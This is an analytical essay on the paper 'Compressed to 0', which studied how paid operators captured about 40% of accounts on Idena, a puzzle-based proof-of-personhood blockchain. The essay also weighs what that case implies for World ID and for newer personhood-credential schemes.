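# Puja Ohlhaver's "Compressed to 0: The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood"

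## The paper, and how Idena verified people

Proof of personhood means showing that an online account belongs to a human being who holds no other account in the same system. In *Compressed to 0* (2024), Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman ask whether power stays equal when every account belongs to a different human and gets the same vote and the same pay. Their evidence comes from Idena, a small blockchain that launched in August 2019 and tested its users with picture puzzles. Power did not stay equal there, and by May 2022, they estimate, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of the accounts.

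Proof of personhood exists because one person can easily open many accounts. If a network gives each account a vote, someone who opens a thousand accounts gets a thousand votes and looks like a thousand people. This is called a Sybil attack. Ordinary websites guard against it by asking for a phone number or a passport, which lets a company or a state decide who counts. Blockchains have no central authority to do this. A blockchain is a ledger kept jointly by many computers, called nodes, which vote on each new batch of transactions (a block). Anyone may start a node. Bitcoin therefore ties votes to computing power (proof of work), and Ethereum ties them to money (proof of stake). Each Ethereum validator requires a deposit of 32 ether, so a person with 320 ether can run ten. This makes it expensive to create many fake voters, but it also gives richer people more say.

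Ohlhaver and colleagues use "proof of personhood" narrowly, for blockchains that try to give votes and income to people instead of to hardware or deposits. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, for evidence that a participant is "real, unique, and reputable", whatever the system behind it.

A private key, a long secret number, controls a blockchain account. Anyone who has a copy can move the money and act as the account holder, and nobody can replace a lost key.

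Basic income is the simplest case for proof of personhood, because a fund that pays the same sum to every account will pay the most to whoever opens the most accounts. A public vote on how AI systems should behave has the same weakness, and generative models make it worse, because they can imitate the writing, voices and faces by which people used to recognise each other online. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) lists both uses among those that need proof of personhood most. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), Bryan Ford based the democratic case on rights. He argued that personhood, unlike identity, which distinguishes people by their attributes, should give each real person a say that they keep even if their identity is stolen or lost. Idena promised one person, one vote and one mining income, and described the income as a form of universal basic income.

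### Authors, interests and scope

Two of the paper's three authors have a financial stake in the network they audit. Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both hold its token, IDNA. Berman is chief operating officer of RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes new voting and market designs. Berman earlier co-founded Democracy Earth, a non-profit that works on digital voting, and co-wrote *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a survey of personhood schemes, with Siddarth, Ivliev and one other author. Ohlhaver, an independent researcher, discloses no token holdings or payment.

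These interests give reasons both to trust and to doubt the account. A founder's report that paid operators captured the network is easier to believe because it is a damaging admission. But in May 2022 Idena switched to a design that pays people partly according to how much they lock up, and an account in which pure equality failed helps justify that change. A founder would also want to believe that the puzzles themselves held up.

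The paper is an audit of one network, Idena, from August 2019 to May 2022. The authors expressly decline to compare Idena with its rivals, including Worldcoin, though readers often take the paper as a critique of iris scanning. Their data contain no iris scans, and they base their conclusions about World ID, Worldcoin's credential, on argument.

### The puzzles and the ceremony

Idena's team, then anonymous, began the project in October 2018 and wanted a test that collected no personal data. The team argued that relying on government ID would exclude people and give their details to a central service, that sensors for faces or eyes can be fooled, and that deepfakes would defeat video. It therefore chose a cognitive test.

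The test is a puzzle that Idena calls a FLIP, for "Filter for Live Intelligent People". It shows the same four pictures in two orders, and the user picks the order that tells a story. In an example from *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025), someone takes flour, mixes it with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes.

Users make the puzzles. As Idena's *FAQ* explains, the software gives each author two random keywords, and the author finds four images that tell a story with a before, an event and an after, then shuffles them to make the false version. The random keywords are meant to stop authors from reusing one easy story and to keep programs from learning a fixed pattern. Authors submit puzzles without answers, and users decide the answers later, in a slower session of 25 to 30 puzzles over half an hour. Idena discards any puzzle on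 which fewer than about two thirds of them agree. It encrypts each new puzzle so that only the few people who must solve it can see it.

In the timed part, users all over the world have under two minutes to solve six puzzles, all starting at the same moment. The start time was 13:30 UTC during the years the paper covers and has been 15:00 UTC since 2023, which in summer is 8 a.m. in San Francisco and 11 p.m. in Beijing. Users repeat this every one to three weeks, with longer gaps as the network grows. Idena calls the interval an epoch, and a user's status expires at the end of each one.

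A newcomer needs an invitation from an existing member, which slows down anyone trying to register accounts in bulk. After one successful ceremony, the newcomer becomes a "newbie", who can earn but cannot vote. After two, the account becomes "verified" according to Ohlhaver and colleagues, although Idena's FAQ lists three. After four, it can become "human". By 2026 the FAQ also included rules from after the study period. The pass marks it lists are 60% in the current timed session, 75% over the last ten, and 75% in the slow session. "Human" status requires 92%. A verified account that fails a session loses its status at once, while a "human" account survives a failure.

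Repetition matters more than the difficulty of any one session. A program that guessed would get at least four of six puzzles right in about a third of sessions, but it would get at least 45 of 60 right over ten sessions only about once in 15,000 attempts.

Idena concedes that it cannot validate people whose disabilities prevent them from solving picture puzzles. In a thread on the research forum Ethresear.ch titled *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?*, one critic who tried the sample puzzles found them very hard and thought they relied on cultural assumptions and sometimes resembled an IQ test. A defender of the project replied that a diverse network would reject culturally biased puzzles because its members would not agree on them.

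### Bots, then and now

Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to generate fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. They are insiders assessing their own system, but later outside research is consistent with their claim. At ETH Zurich, Plesner and colleagues collected 11,674 early puzzles and first tried an older kind of image classifier, based on a 2015 network design, that converts each picture into a string of numbers and then chooses between the two orders. The best version scored 62.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 95.3% for Idena's human users. Such a program might pass a session or two, but it could not maintain an average of 75%.

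Language models narrowed the gap. The ETH team had one model describe each picture in words and a second model choose the better story from the descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 77.9% this way, the best open model scored 75.5%, and fifteen models voting together scored 85.2%. A single model could therefore exceed the score required for "verified", though it fell well short of that for "human".

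A program that solves 77.9% of the puzzles would get four or more right in about 87% of sessions. Because a verified account is lost at its first failure, an attacker would lose half of any batch within about five ceremonies and need new invitations to replace them. Plesner and colleagues concluded that the puzzles "might be flawed" as a security measure, which seems fair for the models of 2024.

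Those scores are now a lower bound on what models can do. The ETH team left out OpenAI's o1, the strongest reasoning model of the time, because of cost and technical trouble, and the models of late 2026 are far better at reasoning about images. They probably match people on puzzles of this kind. However, Idena began adding visual noise to the pictures in August 2022 to confuse image recognition. The puzzles in the ETH test predate the noise, since they came from the first 36 epochs, which at three weeks each would have ended by September 2021 at the latest. It is unclear how much the noise would hinder a current model.

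In June 2026, Idena still said in its FAQ that AI tools would not reach human results. As evidence, it cited the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous sentences, which it described as a problem that more data does not solve. By 2023, researchers had already published an account of how AI defeated that test.

It is unclear whether anyone still takes part in the ceremonies. The network had reached epoch 153 by January 2025. A year later, Human Passport, a service that scores evidence that its users are human, had stopped accepting Idena accounts, according to its *Idena Stamp (Retired)*. CoinGecko's *Idena* page showed the token still trading in mid-July 2026, but a token can keep trading after its network becomes inactive. The price was more than 99% below its September 2020 peak, all the coins in circulation were worth about $134,000, and about $274 worth changed hands in a day.

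### Second accounts

Holding the ceremony everywhere at once makes it hard for one person to validate several accounts by hand. If sessions were staggered, someone could validate one account in the morning and another in the afternoon. A single two-minute window would force them to complete both validations in that time.

The defender on Ethresear.ch said a puzzle usually takes 12 to 15 seconds, and conceded that a few solvers, especially children, might go twice as fast and hold two accounts, though nobody could keep up three. Ohlhaver and colleagues similarly call two accounts "rare" and three "very rare", and say that their evidence is anecdotal. "Rare" looks optimistic, because two accounts mean solving twelve puzzles in 120 seconds, or ten seconds each, which is not much faster than the usual pace. Three would leave under seven seconds per puzzle.

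"Compressed to 0" calls the result "semi-strong" resistance and sees some benefit in leaving room for a second identity. A person with only one possible identity has everything to lose if a thief or a censor takes it, and the paper cites Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who thought that making second identities impossible could do harm. Someone who works fast can gain only one extra account, or perhaps two, while the pools that later formed had hundreds.

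Colluders could also show each other their puzzles in advance. In Idena's example, 100 colluders in a network of 1,000 would know the answers to 10% of the puzzles. Idena estimated that this would let them validate ten extra accounts, and eleven the next time. To grow faster, they would have to bring in more real people.

### Keys, stakes and nodes

A verified account earned money, so its owner might pass the test and then sell the private key. Idena locked up part of the earnings to discourage this. Half of all rewards went to people who took part in the ceremonies, and half went to accounts whose nodes helped produce blocks, known as mining. In both cases, 80% went into a wallet the owner could spend from and 20% stayed locked as an identity stake. If the owner withdrew the stake, the account lost its verified status and could regain it only by passing at least three more ceremonies in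 a row.

A seller can keep a copy of the account's key and withdraw the stake after the sale, which destroys the account. Older accounts have larger stakes, which makes withdrawal more tempting, so a sensible buyer does not pay. Anyone who bought an account anyway would also have to keep passing the tests. Under the FAQ's rules, a verified account may miss two ceremonies in a row, but missing a third ends it. The software then burns the whole stake, though the owner keeps whatever is in the wallet.

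Ohlhaver and colleagues say that this undermined account trading during their study period. The reasoning applies to a sale between strangers, where the seller keeps a copy of the key, but not to an operator who sets up the account, holds the only key from the first day and pays someone by the session to solve the puzzles.

The remaining rule required each person to run their own node in order to mine and vote. The software drew committees of 100 accounts at random to approve each block, and it docked eight hours of mining income from any node that stopped responding. Changing Idena's rules required a supermajority of nodes to install new software. The rule of one node per person was meant to create as many separate nodes as possible, because a group that controls most of them can censor transactions or spend the same coins twice (a 51% attack). Equality also depended on this rule, since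 if many accounts shared a node, their votes and mining pay would pass to whoever ran it. Even so, incomes were never strictly equal, because Idena paid for submitting puzzles and sending invitations, and "human" accounts could do more of both.

Idena also considered hired labour. It argues in its FAQ that an attacker would have to coordinate a great many workers within the same couple of minutes, and that those workers might prefer to validate their own accounts instead. The second point assumes the workers know what an account is worth.

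## How paid pools took control of verified accounts

Within 16 months of Idena's launch, someone had recruited more than 500 real people. Idena's defenders had argued that an attacker would have to keep recruiting them.

The network reached about 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months, mostly through word of mouth among blockchain enthusiasts. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that as it grew, groups of accounts began simultaneously sending their spendable rewards to a single wallet. The rewards then went to exchanges, where the recipient could sell them, and none came back to the accounts on the blockchain. People rarely make transfers by hand at the same moment, so the timing suggested that one program held all the keys.

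Altered copies of Idena's software then appeared that let people solve the puzzles without seeing their account's private key. One programmer's list of changes included "remove dangerous buttons". On 2 December 2020, a Russian operator privately messaged Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency to take part in the ceremonies or recruit others to do so. (The body of the paper gives the date as December 2022, but the captions on the messages give 2020, which fits the other events.) This operator would have had roughly 8% of the network.

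Operators defended the pools as a service. Members did not have to keep a node running, update software or change coins into local money. Some who had learned what their accounts were for came back anyway. An early commenter in *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?* had warned that colluders could present their scheme as a "staking pool".

Idena could not tell how many pools there were, because operators gave each account its own server and internet address. In December 2020 it began showing watermarks with its web address during the puzzles, hoping that people working for a pool would look it up. The watermarks were also meant to stop operators from collecting puzzles and resubmitting them later. The one-way transfers continued, and Idena dropped the watermarks in August 2022. A warning does little for people who cannot read it or have no reason to care, and an operator can replace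 anyone who acts on it. Few participants acted, but in one case an operator complained of theft in the community chat, and the blockchain record suggested that a participant had obtained the key, cashed in the stake and taken the pool's rewards too.

### Puppets

Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. A "strong puppet" does not know that the account has a private key, which only the operator holds. A "semi-strong puppet" has seen the key and shares it with the operator, but does not understand what it is for. Semi-strong puppets may later find out and try to take the money before the operator does. Strong puppets would have to validate a new account because they don't have the key.

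The authors later narrow both definitions by requiring the operator to be unaccountable. Someone who gives a key to an agent they can sue, shame or dismiss is a client. The definitions also exclude a well-informed person who shares a key under threat, because that person knows what the key is worth.

"Compressed to 0" therefore distinguishes two standards of Sybil resistance. A network has de jure resistance if it keeps out bots, so that a different human stands behind each account. To have de facto resistance, it must also keep out humans who act like bots on someone else's instructions. Idena's puzzles could show that a human was present, but not who held the key. A blockchain also doesn't directly record what a participant understands or whether the operator is accountable to them.

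### Delegation made pools visible, and cheaper

In March 2021 Idena let accounts openly join a pool and share its node, an arrangement it called delegation, because expelling the known pools would have driven them back into hiding. Pool operators received each account's spendable rewards and decided how much to pass on. They could also terminate an account and take its stake. In exchange, each pool got a single vote in place of its members' separate votes.

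Delegation let people who just wanted convenience have it without handing over the key to their wallet. Idena gives the example of a family with several nodes, and strongly recommends delegating only to a pool owner one trusts. Delegation did not benefit people whose operator already held their key.

The change also altered the economics. Suppose a pool has *a* accounts. In each epoch an account earns *c* from the ceremony and *m* from mining, its holder's time costs *t*, and a node costs *n*. Ohlhaver and colleagues give the pool's profit *P* as:

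Before delegation: P = a(c + m − t − n)

After delegation: P = a(c + m − t) − n

In an invented example, a pool has 100 accounts. Each account earns $5 from the ceremony and $5 from mining, and costs $3 for the participant's time and $1 for a node. The pool makes $600 per epoch before delegation and $699 after it, because it then pays for one node instead of 100. This saving matters more when the token's price is low. If each account earned only $3.50 in total, the pool would lose $50 before delegation but make $49 after it. A solo user with the same costs would lose 50 cents.

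So a rule intended to expose pools also gave them an advantage over the independent users Idena was built for. And because the network paid rewards from a fixed daily amount, each account a pool added left less for everyone else.

### What an operator could keep

No payroll records from the pools are publicly available, so Ohlhaver and colleagues assume that operators paid the local median wage, which they put at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. From January 2020 to May 2022, an account earned between $1.60 and $98 per epoch, with a median of $14. Counting a ceremony as 15 minutes' work, they convert the minimum to $6.40 an hour and the median to $56. They conclude that an operator could keep about $4 to $55 an hour, or "2x to 55x" the local wage.

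The dollar range follows from these figures, but the upper multiple does not. The top figure of $55 is about 77 times the Indonesian wage, and the authors seem to have reused the dollar figure as the multiple. The 15 minutes are a bigger problem, because the introduction says 30. Even 30 may be too low, since the slow session alone can take that long and making puzzles takes more time. With 30 minutes, the operator's cut becomes about $1 to $27 an hour, or from half the local wage to 38 times it. With a full hour, a Russian operator would have lost money whenever rewards fell to $1.60.

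At the median reward, the business still looks very profitable. Even if the work took an hour, an operator paying the Russian wage would have kept more than five times what the worker got. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, a separate, undated note that describes the same attack, offers a guess of about $20 a month for the cost of controlling someone else's Idena account. With a $14 reward every one to three weeks, an operator would have received between $20 and $60 a month per account, so on that guess some operators would barely have broken even.

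### Who held the accounts, and who held the votes

Once pools were visible, Idena could count them. The table shows how the network changed in the 11 months to May 2022. The reward and vote figures for small pools are the totals minus the figures for the other two groups.

| Type of account | Share of accounts, June 2021 | Share of accounts, May 2022 | Share of rewards, May 2022 | Share of votes, May 2022 |
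|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 62% | 27% | 18% | about 89% |
| In pools of up to 15 | about 15% | about 12% | about 12% | about 9% |
| In pools above 15 | 22% | 61% | 70% | about 2.4% |

The number of solo users stayed between about 4,100 and 5,400 while large pools supplied most of the growth to a peak of 15,778 accounts in mid-April 2022. Large pools also earned more per account, because they kept their nodes running and solo users often did not.

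To find out who ran the largest pools, Ohlhaver and colleagues manually examined 31 that they list as having held more than 100 accounts at some point. They treated pools that sent money to one another as one operator, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 operators. In May 2022, these 23 controlled about 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards: a Russian operator with five pools, an Indonesian operator, and a network of five pools whose origin the researchers could not establish. The reward figures include whatever the operators then paid their participants, an amount that nobody outside the pools knows.

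The pools' formal voting power did not grow in proportion to their accounts, since a pool of 500 accounts had one vote, the same as a pool of two. But the 89% for solo accounts is probably too high. It matches a count that gives every solo account a vote, but only nodes could vote to change Idena's software, and many solo users ran none. Nodes fell from 40% of the network in June 2021 to 9%, or about 1,400 nodes, in April 2022. If each of the 554 pools at that time ran one node, solo users ran about 870, or 61% of the total. That is a majority, but a rule change needed a supermajority. In *IIP-5*, a proposal to change mining pay, the Idena contributor midenaio (2022) also reported that the number of nodes was falling as the network grew, and blamed the concentration of mining rewards.

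Pools could also regain votes by temporarily releasing accounts. On 17 November 2021, a vote on new software had stalled just below its threshold. In *IIP-3*, another contributor, Zen (2022), describes how two pools released a large number of accounts, which immediately recovered their votes. The accounts switched on mining, which counted as a vote for the change, and rejoined their pools after it passed. The transactions Zen lists span 294 blocks, or about 100 minutes at Idena's maximum rate of 4,320 blocks a day.

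Ohlhaver and colleagues are therefore wrong to say in a footnote that "strategic un-delegation was unobserved". They also describe a three-epoch wait before a released account can vote as part of the original rules, but Zen proposed that wait only in February 2022. Zen cited the November vote as a reason for it, while acknowledging that the two pools may have meant well. So for most of the period after March 2021, an operator could turn a pool back into a bloc of votes in an afternoon.

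Operators could also leave paid accounts outside any pool, each with its own node, and keep every vote. Ohlhaver and colleagues acknowledge that some apparently independent accounts may have belonged to operators.

### How firm is the 40%?

The firmest evidence of payment comes from the Russian and Indonesian operators, who together held about 14% of the network in May 2022 and openly confirmed that they paid people to take part. The Indonesian operator, who had more than 1,400 accounts at the peak, argued that pools helped Idena grow by bringing in users who wanted to be "served". The operators' admissions do not establish what the participants knew.

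For the other 26% or so, the authors have to infer both that the operators held the keys and that they were unaccountable. They looked for several signs of key access:

- Accounts in the same pool delegated or terminated themselves simultaneously or one right after another.
- Accounts sent the operator everything they had earned before they joined.
- The operator kept the pool's rewards and sent them to an exchange or a central wallet.
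- The operator ended up with the stakes of terminated accounts.

All 31 pools showed nearly all of these signs, but some signs are stronger evidence than others. The last two could appear even if the operator never had access to members' keys, because delegation itself sent rewards to the operator and let the operator seize stakes. The first two are stronger evidence because delegating an account or sending away its savings requires that account's key. Hundreds of people might follow an instruction in a group chat, but they would be unlikely to do so in perfect sequence. The paper gives no threshold for how close together the transactions had to be, or for how many of a pool's accounts had to show the pattern.

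They also did not run the same test on the 411 pools of up to 15 accounts, which they assume were mostly families and friends. The comparison would have been useful because the same bursts of transactions may well appear when one technically minded relative looks after everyone's accounts. If the bursts did appear there, puppeteers could still have controlled the big pools, but these signs would not be enough to distinguish a puppeteer from a helpful relative.

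Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that operators were unaccountable largely from a lack of evidence for the alternative. If thousands of informed customers had entrusted their keys to custodians, they argue, there should be advertisements for custody services, a few lawsuits and some forum complaints about unpaid money. They found none. They add that Russia, Indonesia and Egypt, where known operators worked, have weak courts, and that new accounts joined large pools soon after validation, as paid recruits would.

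This is suggestive, but weaker evidence than it sounds. The authors did not search the community channels systematically, and a worker in Indonesia would more likely complain to the recruiter than on Idena's Discord server. Weak courts would also explain the lack of lawsuits, even among customers who knew what they had signed up for. And people who received the pay they had agreed to had no reason to complain. The evidence consists of transactions, chats and messages from operators, and the authors did not interview or survey the people who solved the puzzles.

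Another explanation is that many members chose their pool. People who delegated still had to look after a private key, so some might sensibly have left that chore to an operator. In a later proposal, *IIP-8*, Zen (2022) wrote that the old reward structure had made it convenient to delegate to public pools, and that some users now wanted to leave to protect large stakes from pool owners. Those users plainly understood the risk. Ohlhaver and colleagues accept that some pools had willing members and that a pool could drift from cooperation into puppeteering, but they argue that after March 2021 a person who wanted only convenience had little reason to give up the key.

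One Egyptian pool shows how hard it was to classify pools. Its operator posted a video of children taking part, and the authors could not tell whether the children were paid or thought it was a game. Yet the pool sometimes sent equal sums back to its accounts, as a fair operator would. The authors classed it as puppeteering, a choice that barely affects the total because the pool had only 91 accounts in May 2022. Oddly, they include it among the 31 top pools, but they write in the appendix that it peaked at 100 accounts and was not a top pool.

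Puppeteering is the more likely explanation for most of the 40%, but the number is better read as an estimate of accounts that operators controlled than as a count of people who were duped. Equal pay fails either way, because an operator gets the same rewards from a willing client's account as from a puppet's.

Ohlhaver and colleagues suspect that many of the other 84 large pools, with 21.5% of accounts, were also puppeteered, because these pools held little cash. Idena split rewards 80/20 between spendable and locked funds, so a pool that never spent anything should have had about four times as much in its wallet as in stakes. The top 31 pools held about 12% of the expected amount, the 84 other large pools about 26%, and the small pools slightly more than 100%. The 84 pools were therefore paying money out, but an honest operator who paid members promptly would also have had a low balance,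 because the cash was held in the operator's wallet.

By May 2022 many solo users feared the network would collapse. Large pools were selling their coins as soon as they received them, which pushed down the price. Solo users still had most of the votes and used them to tie rewards partly to the size of an account's stake.

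## What Idena's failure implies for World ID and newer schemes

Ohlhaver and colleagues think that World ID, the iris-based scheme that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, could fail as Idena did. They argue that some people will sell accounts that earn money if they can. Once stakes and repeated tests make buying accounts risky, as on Idena, the next cheapest attack is to pay people for their time and keep control of their accounts. They compare this to crime in Italy, where violence against local politicians increased after their pay rose, perhaps because the politicians had become more expensive to bribe.

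World ID already had a black market when Ohlhaver and colleagues wrote their paper. In May 2023, people on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering verified World App accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. That July, two critics repeated an allegation that a World ID had once cost $30. Ohlhaver and colleagues take the sales as a possible sign that World lacked the protections Idena had. If World added those protections, puppeteering could follow.

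Neither network went through the whole sequence. Idena's stakes discouraged trading from the start of the study period, so its pools did not grow out of an earlier market in accounts. World accounts were sold, but the paper has no evidence that they were rented. The sequence still makes economic sense, since someone who can buy an account for $30 has little reason to keep paying its owner. But sale and rental could exist side by side, and judging by Idena, a market in accounts need not come first.

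### World in 2026

World had verified more than 3 million people when the paper came out. By its own count, cited in Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026), it has now verified about 18 million, more than a thousand times Idena's peak. People in more than 150 countries can download World's app (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026), but the "Proof of Human" credential still requires a visit to an Orb, the device that photographs a person's face and irises.

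The business has changed too. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, writes that the company now talks less about its WLD token, which has lost about 95% of its peak value, and more about distinguishing people from bots. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that in October 2026 the company launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and checks on AI agents. It also opened World ID to all of Zoom's business customers and offers to put an Orb in a client's office so employees can sign up there.

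The Zoom product compares a live selfie, frames from the video call, and the Orb's original picture of the user's face, which stays on the user's phone. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the user's video for 24 hours, or for up to 30 days if the employer prefers. The selfie check, called Face Auth, began as a pilot in September 2024, more than a year after the reported sales.

Face Auth makes a World ID harder to sell, because the buyer needs the seller's face whenever a service requires the check. It also gives the buyer a reason to keep paying the seller. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe this shift from sale to rental, so their argument fits World in 2026 better than it did in 2023, at least for services that use Face Auth.

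Authorities have objected to how World recruited people. Torpey reports that in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, finding that World had used its token to induce people to consent. That October, the Philippines' National Privacy Commission issued a cease-and-desist order, saying the token payments were an "undue influence" that made consent invalid. Indonesia, where one of Idena's largest pools operated, suspended the project in May 2025.

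The Kenyan and Philippine rulings concern consent to a scan and don't directly address who controls an account afterwards. But people who get scanned only for the payment, and see no other use for the credential, are probably the most willing to pass it to someone else.

### How alike the two networks are

Idena tested everyone every one to three weeks, but its puzzles could not verify that the same person had come back. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* describes how an attacker can exploit this weakness in schemes with repeated events by sending a different "minion" each time to maintain one false identity. Idena's operators could therefore replace a worker who quit or asked for more money. With Face Auth, an operator needs the same person every time, and that person can refuse or demand a larger share. This makes renting World IDs riskier for the operator.

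Tying each account to a body also makes recovery harder for people who lose control of their accounts. An Idena puppet who discovered the scheme could get an invitation and validate a new account. Someone who has sold a World ID can't simply register again, because the Orb checks for irises it has seen before. World therefore lets people return to an Orb, cancel the old ID and get a new one. This should also make buyers wary, since a seller could cancel the ID after taking the money.

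Ohlhaver and colleagues noted that World had not launched this service by December 2023. Under the plan in World's white paper, the service would not restore the person's wallet. The wallet has its own private key, unrelated to the iris scan, so an operator who set up the wallet could keep its contents. Reissue could also let a thief with stolen iris data and a way to fool the Orb take over someone's ID. According to the white paper, determined attackers may manage to fool an Orb.

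The financial incentives are harder to compare. Idena's pools kept growing even as rewards fell towards $2 per epoch. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect World's rewards to be much larger, because its founders hope to distribute a basic income paid for by AI. But the white paper says this would need separate funding, such as a share of an AI company's profits. Until someone provides that funding, the incentive to capture World IDs on a large scale comes mainly from a token that has lost most of its value and from any services that require the credential.

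World also lacks the saving from shared nodes, which was one of the forces that favoured large pools on Idena. World ID holders don't run nodes, so they have less work to hand over and an operator has less to save. This makes it less likely that a few operators will dominate, but it doesn't rule out rental, since Idena's pools had begun to grow before operators could share nodes.

### "Free but forced"

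Ohlhaver and colleagues also worry about what happens if one scheme becomes dominant. As more people join a network that hands out votes and income, staying out becomes a greater disadvantage. If operators have already captured part of the network, newcomers may join just to avoid being outvoted. Each joins voluntarily, but their combined choices leave nobody a real alternative. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this "free but forced", drawing on *Network Power*, David Singh Grewal's 2008 book about how dominant standards become hard to refuse. A partly captured network could therefore keep growing even if its members no longer thought it fair.

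Idena was far too small to test this idea, and World is still far from dominant. Its 18 million users are about one person in 450 worldwide, so most people lose nothing by staying out. Other issuers may also compete with it. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes that governments and other trusted bodies issue such credentials side by side, with each issuer giving a person at most one. People could then choose an issuer they trust. But one person could also hold credentials from several issuers, so a vote that accepted them all would no longer guarantee one vote per person.

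Employers may compel people to join World before global votes do. If a company installs an Orb in the office and expects a badge in every meeting, its employees have little choice, even if few people use World elsewhere.

### Proofs about keys

Cryptographers have studied the related problem of how a voter can sell a vote and prove to the buyer that they will keep the bargain. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs programs even the machine's owner can't alter. Alice can lock her voting key inside one, with a program that will sign a ballot only for Bob. Mallory, who wants Bob to win, can then pay her without having to trust her. Researchers call a hidden group that buys votes this way a "dark DAO", after the decentralised autonomous organisations that run on blockchain rules.

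There are two main defences. A receipt-free voting system gives voters no way to prove how they voted. A proof of complete knowledge, which Mahimna Kelkar and colleagues proposed in 2023, works before the vote by making the voter show that she can use her key for any purpose. She can't do that if she has locked it up.

Neither proofs of complete knowledge nor deposits would have stopped Idena's pools. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that a proof of complete knowledge shows that someone has full use of a key, but not that they are the right person, so an operator who created the key would pass. In MACI, an anti-collusion voting system that Buterin proposed, anyone who gets hold of a voter's key can take the voter's deposit, which discourages voters from sharing the key. This doesn't deter a person who has never seen the key and doesn't know about the deposit. Ohlhaver and colleagues add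 that blocking vote-buying on the blockchain may encourage buyers to hire people instead, because hiring them is cheap.

Face Auth closes part of this gap by checking that the right person is present. It can't show who decides how the account votes.

### Protecting people when they register

Bryan Ford's group at EPFL, a Swiss university, keeps one person, one vote and tries to make voters hard to coerce or bribe. Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* defines digital personhood as requiring that people can express their "true and uncoerced preferences". In the group's voter-registration system, TRIP, each voter goes alone into a booth, where a machine prints one real credential and as many fake ones as the voter wants. The credentials look alike, and only the voter knows which is real. If the voter sells a fake one, the system accepts its votes but silently leaves them out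 of the count, so buyers have little reason to pay for a credential they can't check.

This would prevent the worst feature of Idena's pools, in which the operator held a recruit's only key from the first day, because the operator can't follow the recruit into the booth. A recruit who doesn't care might still hand over the real credential, but the operator could never be sure it was real. The system needs supervised registration sites, which Idena was designed to do without. World already scans people in person at its Orbs and could in principle add a similar step.

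However, fake credentials protect only votes. If the real credential also pays an income, an operator can identify it by seeing where the money arrives.

### What rented votes would cost

Porobov proposes to compare schemes by their price of forgery, which is the cost per account of gaining control by any means, including hiring real people. This avoids having to decide whether a puppet counts as a fake. The formula is:

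Price of forgery = marginal cost per account + (fixed costs + profit) / number of accounts

Porobov puts the cost of a validated Idena account in 2022 at about $20 a month. This matches the guess in *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, though credit for the figure goes to Ohlhaver and colleagues.

In an invented example, a network has 9,000 voters and a $1 million fund, and an operator wants to control 5,000 votes for a month. Each account costs $20 to rent, recruiters and software cost $5,000, and the operator wants $5,000 in profit. The price of forgery is then $20 + $10,000/5,000, or $22 per account. A majority would cost $110,000, about a ninth of the fund. If the operator wanted only 1,000 votes, the price would be $30 each, because the same $10,000 would be spread over fewer accounts. In practice, rents would probably rise as willing people became harder to find.

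Votes on Idena could have cost even less, because rented accounts also earned rewards, and the median reward would have covered a rent of $20. Before March 2021, when pools still had one vote per account, an operator who broke even on the rewards got the votes for free. A credential that carries both an income and a vote therefore subsidises anyone who wants to buy votes.

Teaching people what their accounts are worth would do more to protect their income than their votes. Someone who knows that an account pays $14 per epoch has no reason to give it up for $2. But a single vote rarely decides anything, so even a well-informed person might sell it for very little.

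### Reception and newer schemes

Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation scheduled a 75-minute online session on the paper for 13 June 2024, as part of its *GETTING-Plurality* workshop series. Ohlhaver was to present the paper and Judith Donath was to comment on it. Donath, a former director of the MIT Media Lab's Sociable Media Group, was writing a book about technology, trust and deception.

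Two papers from 2026 use Idena as a warning. Porobov argues that Idena's team could have found the problem early by offering people small, gradually rising sums to destroy their accounts. The sum at which pool operators began to accept would have shown how cheaply they could get accounts. Porcelli cites the pools as evidence that the limits of a personhood scheme depend in practice on what an identity costs and who will sell one.

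Porobov and Porcelli both simplify the result. Porobov attributes the 40% to "a small handful" of operators, but there were 23. Porcelli writes that puppeteers rented Idena's keys, which leaves out the workers who never had a key to rent. Neither examines how reliable the 40% figure is.

Porcelli's own scheme would use the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026. A person shows the wallet to an issuer and receives a fixed number of anonymous tokens, *k*, for a set period. A token shows a website that a person vouches for the visitor, without revealing who that person is. Someone who rents out their tokens can supply a site with at most *k* visitors per period for each issuer the site accepts. If *k* is one and the site accepts only one issuer, renting out the token means giving up their own visit.

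However, Idena already had roughly one account per person, and its pools still grew. A cap limits how much each person can sell, but an operator can still hire more people. The cap also isn't secure yet, because the current wallet design lets one person use several pseudonyms with the same issuer. Porcelli accepts that renting would remain possible and mentions an experimental token that would let a buyer steal the seller's secret. Like MACI's deposit, this would deter only people who know the risk.

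The same objection applies to Adler and colleagues' claim that malicious actors would find it difficult to obtain many personhood credentials. Idena's largest operators gathered verified accounts by the hundred. Requiring an in-person visit would make recruitment slower and more expensive, but the size of the effect depends on wages and travel rather than cryptography.

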